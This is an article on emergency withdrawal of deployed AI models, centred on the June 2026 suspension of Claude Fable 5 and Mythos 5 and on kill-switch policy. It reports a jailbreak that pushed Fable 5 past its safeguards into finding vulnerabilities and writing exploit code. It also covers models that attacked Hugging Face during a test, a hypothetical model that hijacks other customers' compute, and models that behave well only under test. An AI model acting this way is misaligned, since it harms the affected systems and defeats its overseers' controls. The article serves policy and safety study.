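# Emergency withdrawal of a deployed AI model

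## What it means to withdraw a deployed model

An AI model is deployed once people outside the company that made it can use it. Withdrawing the model means making it unavailable to some or all of its users, temporarily or permanently. AI companies routinely retire old models with months of warning. An emergency withdrawal comes without that warning because the provider, or a government that intervenes, has come to think the model is dangerous. The best-documented case is the American company Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model. Anthropic disabled both for all its customers on 12 June 2026, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced.

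Full withdrawal is the most extreme restriction a developer can place on a released model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early attempt to plan for models that turn out to be dangerous after release, uses its title phrase for all such restrictions, from blocking one user to shutting the model down. They all depend on how a hosted model reaches its users.

### How a hosted model reaches its users

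A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Software loads the file onto specialised chips and uses it to turn one piece of text into another. The provider of a hosted model keeps the file on servers it controls and sells customers the use of it without giving them a copy. A customer's program sends a request over the internet to the provider's application programming interface (API). The request contains an account key, the text to process and the name of a model, such as claude-fable-5. The server checks the key, looks up the model by name, runs the text through the weights and returns the answer.

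A provider can therefore end access to a model by making its servers stop accepting the model's name. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's running list of models and retirement dates, a request for a retired model fails with a "not found" error. Requests for other models still work. Unlike the maker of a faulty car or an insecure browser, the provider doesn't have to recall a product or persuade customers to install an update. The decision may take weeks, but the provider can shut off access in minutes, at least on its own servers.

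Many customers, however, reach the model through another company's cloud. When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, Anthropic sold it through its own API and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Microsoft's documentation says that a customer on its cloud subscribes to Claude through the Azure Marketplace and sends requests to a Microsoft address, in Anthropic's format. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced two routes. Anthropic operates the first, Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS handles billing and login. The second, Amazon Bedrock, runs inside AWS's infrastructure, and AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that model makers cannot access the accounts where AWS runs their models. It therefore seems that Anthropic cannot itself switch off a model in Bedrock and must have AWS do it, which adds at least the time needed to contact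 AWS.

Products are built on top of the cloud services. GitHub, the code-hosting company, builds models from several makers into Copilot, its assistant for programmers. On launch day GitHub (2026) announced Fable 5 for Copilot in code editors, on the command line, on phones and in a cloud agent. (An agent is software in which a model carries out a task over many steps, using tools and keeping a record of its progress.) Three days later GitHub added a note at the top of the announcement to say that it had suspended Fable 5 across all of Copilot and that the other Claude models were unaffected. It apologised for the disruption. A programmer reading the note had an account with GitHub and may well never have dealt with Anthropic.

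The chain can run further. Make is a service that businesses use to link their applications into automatic workflows. That month, its *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users that any workflow calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. If a shop sorts its complaints with such a workflow, the people complaining are one step further along the chain and are unlikely to know that a model is involved. A dependent customer of a model is anyone in this chain whose work or product stops or degrades when the model is withdrawn. The provider can contact only some of them directly. Anthropic emails customers who are using a retiring model on its own API, but advises those on cloud platforms, including one it operates itself, to look up the dates rather than wait for an email.

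### Outages, retirements and other ways to lose a model

A customer can lose access to a model in several ways that resemble a withdrawal, and each leaves the customer with different options. Those options depend largely on whether the provider's other models are still running, because one of them is often the easiest fallback (whatever takes over when the model is unavailable).

| Event | Who is affected | The provider's other models |
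|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Some or all users of the model | Keep running |
| Outage | Whoever calls during the fault | May fail as well |
| Planned retirement | All users, from an announced date | Keep running |
| Rollback | Users get an earlier version | Keep running |
| Ban on one customer | That customer | Keep running for everyone else |
| Failure of the provider | All users | Stop, except perhaps copies that resellers run |

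An outage is an unintended fault that the provider is trying to fix. It can affect more services than a withdrawal does. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026) records a 35-minute fault on 4 February 2026 that affected the company's chat application, API and coding tool together. Other outages affect only one model. On 16 July 2026, after Fable 5 had returned to service, Copilot users encountered errors with it for four and a half hours. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports an average error rate of 1.4% and a peak of about 31%, and attributes the fault to the upstream provider. Users could avoid it by picking another model. A second fault followed two weeks later and lasted about an hour, according to GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026).

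In its first minutes, a withdrawal may look much like an outage to a customer's software, because requests fail in both cases, but it calls for a different response. A program that waits and retries will get through an hour-long outage, whereas after a withdrawal it will keep retrying for as long as the model is unavailable.

Models are ordinarily withdrawn through planned retirement. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones and gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Every retirement it announced in 2026 came with 60 to 62 days' notice. As of November 2026, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, at least three months for specialised variants, and sometimes as little as two weeks for previews. On 14 October 2026, however, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on 14 January 2027. That is only three months'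 notice, although both appear to be generally available models.

OpenAI's notice periods also have an exception, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". In the August 2026 version of its policy, *Deprecations*, OpenAI promised to give as much notice as it reasonably could in such cases, but the November version omits that sentence. Microsoft, which sells models from many makers, normally gives 60 days' notice by email but reserves the right to an "emergency retirement with shortened notice" if it finds a compliance or security problem. These are two of the largest sellers, and neither sets a minimum notice period for emergencies.

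Companies that resell a model or build it into products set their own withdrawal schedules, which can be shorter than the maker's. In practice, users get the notice given by whichever company in the chain stops offering the model first. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, gives 14 days' notice. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July that it would drop Claude Opus 4.5 from Copilot on 1 September, nearly five months before Anthropic's withdrawal date of 22 January 2027.

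Requests can keep working after a model is retired. For its standard deployments, Microsoft can switch a customer's existing setup to the successor model, which then answers the requests. It did this on 31 March 2026, when it retired two versions of GPT-4o and moved their users to GPT-5.1. In a rollback, the provider finds a fault in a new version and restores the earlier one. OpenAI did so in late April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable. Customers lose the new version but keep the service, which may be a little worse or merely different. A rollback needs an earlier version that the provider can still run, which is one practical reason to preserve old weights, as Anthropic has committed to do.

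A provider can bring back a model it has retired. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The blogger Simon Willison remarked that people who relied on the model for advice about their lives might feel a sudden loss when it was removed without warning. Some paying users did object, and OpenAI (2026) says it restored GPT-4o because they wanted more time to move their work and preferred the older model. OpenAI did not roll back GPT-5, which stayed available alongside GPT-4o. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, it announced the date 15 days ahead. It kept the model available through its API, so a provider can withdraw a model from its consumer application while business customers continue to use it.

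A provider bans a customer's account because of what that customer has done, but withdraws a model because of what the model can do, whoever is using it. O'Brien and colleagues class a ban as the narrowest user-based restriction, and it leaves all other users' access unchanged.

The provider's own failure, for example through insolvency, would be the worst of these events for a customer who depends on the model. The usual fallback is another model from the same company, and that would become unavailable too. A copy in a reseller's cloud might keep running for a while if the contract allowed it, but the company that made it would no longer be around to fix it.

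### Why nobody can withdraw an open-weight model

Everything so far assumes that the weights stay on servers controlled by the provider or its resellers. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without sending requests to the maker's servers, where they could be refused. The maker can take down the download page or change the licence for later versions, but it cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their plan for this reason, calling the restrictions they discuss "largely unenforceable" for such models.

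Galactica is a clear example, because Meta withdrew its public demonstration but could not withdraw the models themselves. Meta's AI laboratory released Galactica in November 2022 as a language model for science. *Galactica's dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) describes a set of six models, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) declared the models open source. The demonstration ran on a website, and Meta took it down after three days.

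Accounts of what happened to the models differ slightly. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) reported that only researchers who asked could still have them, while Snoswell and Burgess (2022), in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, wrote twelve days after the shutdown that the model's code was still available for anyone to use. Later events favour the second account. About fourteen months after the shutdown, *GeoGalactica* (2024) described an earth sciences model that a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a partner institute had built by further training the 30-billion-parameter Galactica, starting from the copy released on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

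A provider can withdraw a model only while no one else has the weights, and requiring people to fill out a form before downloading them also does little to stop them from spreading. Meta required a form for its next model, Llama, in February 2023, and about a week after the release someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, according to VentureBeat.

### Two withdrawals that cost little

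Providers were urgently withdrawing AI systems well before many businesses depended on them. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut it down 16 hours later, after it began posting inflammatory and offensive messages. Tay drew on its conversations with people to compose replies, and Microsoft blamed trolls for attacking it through those conversations. No company had built Tay into a product, so its removal interrupted no one's work.

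The Galactica demonstration was nearly as easy to give up. Users had found that it produced fluent scientific prose that was often wrong. When Snoswell and Burgess asked it about their own fields, it confused the details of related algorithms, and another user got it to write a paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research at Meta, later told VentureBeat that Galactica had never been meant as a product and that Meta closed the demonstration so that people would not be misled into using it. Some researchers regretted the closure, and Pineau was still getting requests for the model a year later. But the demonstration had been up for only three days, which gave people little time to come to rely on it, and those who wanted the model for serious work could get the weights.

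Fable 5 had also been public for only three days when Anthropic disabled it. By then, four companies' platforms were selling it, Copilot listed it in its menus, and AWS had advertised it for work that runs for long periods without intervention. It is debatable how much anyone had come to depend on it in that time. But from the first day, it was available through other companies' products, so a withdrawal could affect those companies and their customers in a way that was never possible with Tay.

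Withdrawing a model prevents the harm people would have done with it through the provider's servers, but it also harms customers who depend on it and interrupts unfinished agent tasks. A delay gives misusers more time with the model, but it also gives customers who have been warned time to switch to a fallback or save an agent's work. How quickly to withdraw a model, and which users should lose access first, depend on which of these harms grows faster in the hours at stake.

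## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions that differ in their safeguards. Mythos 5, which lacked Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend software and infrastructure against attack. Fable 5 was available to everyone, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor an exchange and stop the main model from answering when a request looks dangerous. If a classifier caught a request about hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a switch.

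Anthropic wrote that it was probably impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards and unlock a whole range of harmful behaviour at once. Outside testers had found none in more than 1,000 hours of trying for a bounty, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic hoped to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch, and kept all customers' traffic for 30 days so that its staff could look for attacks. The US government knew about the launch. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had notified officials several times and they had not objected.

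Over the next three weeks, access to the two models changed three times.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anyone | Project Glasswing partners |
| Evening of 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations on a government list |
| 1 July | Anyone, starting with Anthropic's own services | The listed US organisations, with other partners still under discussion |

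### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its models. Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The finding reached the government partly by chance. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 June that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. According to Axios, at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank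 CNAS, reports that researchers at several companies jailbroke the model, but Anthropic's account covers only Amazon's report.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that, on a call at 1 pm Eastern time, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had not heard of such a threat before. Both versions could be accurate if the morning's conversations were about a jailbreak and nobody mentioned national security until the afternoon. Fable 5 was still online when the 90 minutes ran out. The written directive arrived at 5:21 pm, by Anthropic's account, and users had lost access by about 10 pm. President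 Trump had approved the decision, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

Later accounts often link the 90 minutes to the written order. The Decoder made this link, as did *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a July review by the law firm Spencer Fane. But Anthropic wrote that the order took effect immediately, which suggests stricter terms. The four and a half hours between the letter and the loss of access seem to be the time Anthropic took to comply, not a grace period.

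### What the government ordered, and why

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", according to the text in NewsTimes (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. The letter did not order a general shutdown. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, because US export rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

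Lutnick used an "is informed" notice, which lets the department tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence to export something. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn.

The definition of a foreign person excluded citizens and lawful residents of the United States, so Anthropic could legally have kept serving them. But it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, because the account key on a request does not reveal the user's citizenship. The company therefore disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running. If it had known who its users were, the same letter might have led to a partial withdrawal. Anthropic did know the Glasswing partners by name, but they may well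 employ foreign nationals, which could be why it disabled Mythos 5 as well.

The letter justified the controls by citing an unacceptable risk that the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia would obtain or use the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Lutnick cited an export rule on military-intelligence uses and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. He did not explain which intelligence uses the models made possible, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and Anthropic made the same complaint. A company spokesperson also said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. On 18 June members of Congress asked the department for the factual basis of its finding, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026).

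Officials speaking to reporters instead cited the jailbreak and Anthropic's reaction to it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at the company. The source said "this would have never happened" if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. CNAS likewise says the order came after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak at once and disable access. An administration official added that other companies' models did not count as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

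This position is coherent, because a hole in the safeguards matters more when the model behind them is more capable, and a company that dismisses the first report may dismiss a worse one. It also fits the letter if officials feared that a foreign intelligence service would use a jailbreak to get Mythos's hacking abilities out of Fable 5, though Lutnick did not say so explicitly. But the government has not shown publicly that Amazon's technique unlocked any of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

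### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complied with the order and disputed the reasons for it on the same evening. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and it argued that other public models could find them too (a claim that needs separate examination). It wrote that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. No tester had yet found a universal one. Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over a single one would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by every leading developer. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statutory process.

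Some security specialists took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask. She considered the government's response "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic had given her the report, however, so her review was arranged by one party to the dispute. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

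Anthropic's description of the finding also changed. On 12 June it wrote that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. On 30 June it disclosed that the model had also produced a demonstration of an exploit, though it still called the behaviour routine defensive work and a borderline case for the safeguards. A few days later Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should stop. The list includes exploit development, as one of the high-risk activities that both attackers and professional testers carry out. A company source told Reuters that the vulnerabilities had been known and patched earlier, and one demonstration against an old flaw is probably of little use to an attacker. But even on Anthropic's account, the model did something its safeguards were supposed to block. Officials were right to want that fixed, though their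 case for an immediate shutdown is much weaker.

Relations between the two sides were already bad. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply-chain risk". None of the reporting establishes that this quarrel caused the June order, but the quarrel may help explain why a disagreement over one bug report escalated within a day.

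### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On Monday 15 June they went to the Commerce Department, where Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, joined the meeting. Lutnick held regular calls with the company.

Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, came back first. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He dropped the licence requirement for giving Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The order of return makes sense if the concern was who had access to the model, since the government could name every organisation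 that would get Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. He cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The letter credited Anthropic with taking steps "in close coordination with the US government", according to Frenkel and Swanson of the *New York Times*. It also said that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these and future models, and to inform the government of any malicious activity, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas,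 Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to re-enable it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. The public had gone between 18 and 19 days without the model. Mythos 5 was again available to the approved US organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other US and foreign partners.

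The main technical change was a new classifier that Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it does not measure how well the safeguards would work against a new one.

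The new classifier flags even more of programmers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them still doesn't reach anything dangerous. It calls this a safety margin. Anthropic had already made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and users were complaining about it before the new classifier.

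The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate on 12 June, and it is unclear how much safer the model became in the meantime.

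Anthropic also made commitments about future models. If a model materially advances abilities that matter to national security, Anthropic will give designated government partners expanded early access to the model and its safeguards so they can test both before broad release. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It will also provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work with other companies towards a shared voluntary standard. Some of this was already under way. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and an executive order Trump signed on 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

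The 12 June letter had restricted only foreign nationals' access, but they got Fable 5 back on the same terms as everyone else. None of the changes Anthropic announced involves checking a user's nationality. In practice, the settlement dealt with the jailbreak and the government's wish to see models earlier.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Much of the June dispute was about how serious one jailbreak was, and there was no agreed way to measure that. On 30 June, citing this gap, Anthropic proposed a common scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Anthropic had published a fuller draft by 3 July. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

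| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do as much | It significantly speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

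The sum of the scores determines the Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for instance if no fix is possible in the near term, but may not lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

Capability gain depends on what other tools and models are available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw then, before any other tool could find it, would have been rated serious. Today the same output would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. An awkward consequence is that ratings fall as dangerous abilities spread. If several widely available models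 could mount the same attack, a jailbreak that unlocked it in one more model would get a low rating, however much damage the attack could do.

Amazon's finding would presumably have scored CJS-0 as well, since Anthropic reports that weaker models reproduced everything in it. The government might have disputed that score, but the argument would then have been about whether an attacker could already do the same thing with other tools, which testers can check in an afternoon. The officials also complained that Anthropic was too confident to take the report seriously. A scale of this kind could not have settled that complaint, because it does not measure how companies respond to jailbreaks.

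The draft also covers how fast a developer should react. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastating effect on power grids or banking systems, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it had confirmed the severity, but it did not promise to withdraw the model. The company also said it was setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it opened a programme through which outside researchers can submit cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* judges the programme markedly more transparent than usual, because researchers need not sign a secrecy agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other developers. However, the programme does not pay researchers, and its scope is narrow.

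Progress since then has been slow. Security practitioners quickly compared the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard method of rating software flaws, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as explicitly modelled on that system. In August the White House announced its own framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but did not release it publicly, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). On 10 November Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. The system, still a proposal five months after the shutdown, grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match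 three of Anthropic's four criteria, so it is probably a later form of the July draft.

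## The case for being able to cut off access at once

Claude Fable 5 went through extensive outside testing, yet Amazon's jailbreak became known within two days of the model's launch. O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons to expect testing to keep missing problems. Test methods are young, and a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can try. Some dangers appear only after people connect the model to other software or determined attackers target it. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

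A model can also become more dangerous after release even if its weights don't change. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts customers can send each hour. Agents that used to stall a few minutes into every hour now run without a break, start-ups package them for the public, and someone soon uses them to destabilise a small country's government. A test of the original product probably wouldn't have covered this.

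A provider needs a way to act after release. Supporters of cutting off all access want a remedy that works within minutes and covers every user. Whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks depends a good deal on what happens while people deliberate.

### What a delay costs

Suppose attackers automate a jailbreak and the harmful output doubles every hour. If the first hour produces one unit, the total after n hours is 2ⁿ − 1 units. A provider that stops the model after two hours has let through 3 units, and one that stops it after six hours has let through 63, about half of them in the last hour. If the misuse were steady, the same delay would only triple the harm. The case for acting within minutes is therefore much stronger when software can copy and rerun an attack than when people type each prompt by hand.

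Models can now carry out attacks themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had attacked Hugging Face's data pipelines during an internal test, an incident it called "unprecedented", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Cutting off customers would not have stopped the attack, because OpenAI was running the models. But the incident is good evidence that an intrusion no longer needs a person at each step, and therefore that misuse could grow before a committee has time to meet.

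O'Brien and colleagues imagine an emergency that begins at 1 am, when one copy of a model, which a user has asked to develop an antiviral drug, starts hijacking other customers' requests to get more computing power. About 15% of requests get irrelevant answers in the first hour, rising to about 30% over the next. Once users have marked 3% of responses as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit closes access to all but a few essential customers. Security staff work out what is happening by 5 am, and their team leader shuts the model down under written instructions while the chief executive is asleep.

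An automatic stop reacts only to what its designers chose to measure, so even in this story it is slow. People see only about a tenth of the bad answers, since the rest go straight into other software, so complaints cannot exceed 1.5% of all requests in the first hour. If the 3% limit counts all requests, it trips only when the hijacked share reaches 30%, about two hours in.

Delay matters most when nobody can undo the harm. If a model explains how to design a new pathogen, then by the time the user has the text "the (potential) damage has been done", and the paper treats the theft of a model's weights as similarly irreversible. Shutting the model down afterwards can only prevent further incidents. A provider can end a mistaken shutdown by restoring access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, although customers don't get back the time they lost. Because a shutdown is easier to reverse than these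 harms, providers have a reason to act on an early and uncertain warning.

The case for cutting off everyone, including trusted customers, is that harm may continue through any access that remains. In the antiviral scenario, the essential customers who keep access continue to receive irrelevant answers until the full shutdown. In another scenario, a model is giving out instructions for making airborne rabies, and its provider decides against sparing approved customers because attackers could break into their accounts. O'Brien and colleagues invented both scenarios and could choose details that made a full shutdown necessary, but the second depends on account theft, which is fairly common.

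Consulting customers before cutting off access takes time and warns any misusers among them. The paper proposes negotiating the terms beforehand. Contracts would permit emergency restrictions, exempt them from uptime guarantees and settle what refunds are due, so that the expense doesn't influence the decision. An instant stop does make investigations harder, because investigators sometimes leave an intruder connected for a while to learn who it is and how to keep it out.

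People were calling for this power before the current models existed. O'Brien and colleagues note that at a US Senate hearing in July 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Senator Richard Blumenthal discussed the need for enforceable ways to recall dangerous models from the market. Three years later, the government made Anthropic withdraw a model.

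### Deciding the triggers beforehand

Microsoft and Meta withdrew Tay and the Galactica demonstration before either had "accumulated significant downstream dependencies". O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model as more products come to rely on it. Customers, shareholders and perhaps regulators will object, and a rival that keeps selling will take the business. A provider is therefore likely to be most reluctant when its model has the most users, and presumably the most people misusing it. The best time to decide what would justify a withdrawal is before release, when nobody depends on the model.

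The paper works through an example for biological weapons. The trigger is demonstrable evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or using the same abilities to design a harmless one. The company then calls an emergency meeting, keeps access open only for safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to an older model. Even in this case, the planned response is not a full shutdown. The plan should also name who may act. One precedent is the cord that lets any worker halt Toyota's production line.

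If testers cannot foresee every danger, neither can the people who write the triggers, and the dangers they list are likely to be the ones that testing catches anyway. O'Brien and colleagues partly address this by keeping a manual trigger for unforeseen cases and training staff on general levels of severity. But a manual trigger brings back the reluctance that fixed triggers were supposed to remove. Letting security staff use it without the chief executive's approval would help, provided the company doesn't punish them for a false alarm.

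### California's shutdown clause and its successors

California came close to putting both the switch and the triggers into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training began, the developer had to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping three things:

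- the training of the model
- the model itself, where the developer controls it
- all derivatives of the model that the developer controls, such as copies and versions with limited further training

The wording about control excluded copies of an open-weight model that other people had downloaded. Operators of large computing clusters also had to be able to shut down a customer's models.

The developer's written safety protocol also had to describe in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. The developer had to implement the protocol as written, so ignoring a trigger it had set would probably have broken the law. When shutting down, it had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk that doing so "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on physical or economic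 security, public health or safety in the state. It didn't set a limit on acceptable disruption or require a fallback.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but wanted rules with a firmer empirical basis. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, critics had said the shutdown clause was technically infeasible and would hinder open-source development.

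Almost none of the clause survived in the successor bill, SB 53. In July 2025 the committee proposed that SB 53 should at least make developers disclose whether they could shut a model down. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, does not require developers to have that ability or to disclose whether they have it. Large developers must publish how they approach "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", but they may decide for themselves whether their response includes shutdown. In May 2026 the California Governor's Office (2026) reported that other states had adopted laws modelled on SB 53.

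The idea of an AI kill switch came back in 2026. California Governor Newsom signed an executive order in September convening experts to develop new safety measures, and he wants a kill switch to be among them (Chen, 2026, *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require large providers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access and suspend particular accounts. Lieu also wants the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*).

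The bill's triggers for an emergency order include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from monitoring, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The last of these comes too late to prevent the harm. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 seems to fit none of them. The Hugging Face breach may not qualify either, because the bill excludes structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. A lawyer might reply that a test is no longer a test once it reaches another company's servers. Still, the bill may miss the incident that prompted it, which shows how hard triggers are to write. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would pull such a switch, what it would shut off and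 when. At the end of November the bill was still in committee.

### Reactors, trading firms and stock markets

Supporters of an AI kill switch often cite emergency stops in other industries. The strength of each comparison depends on what the stop does.

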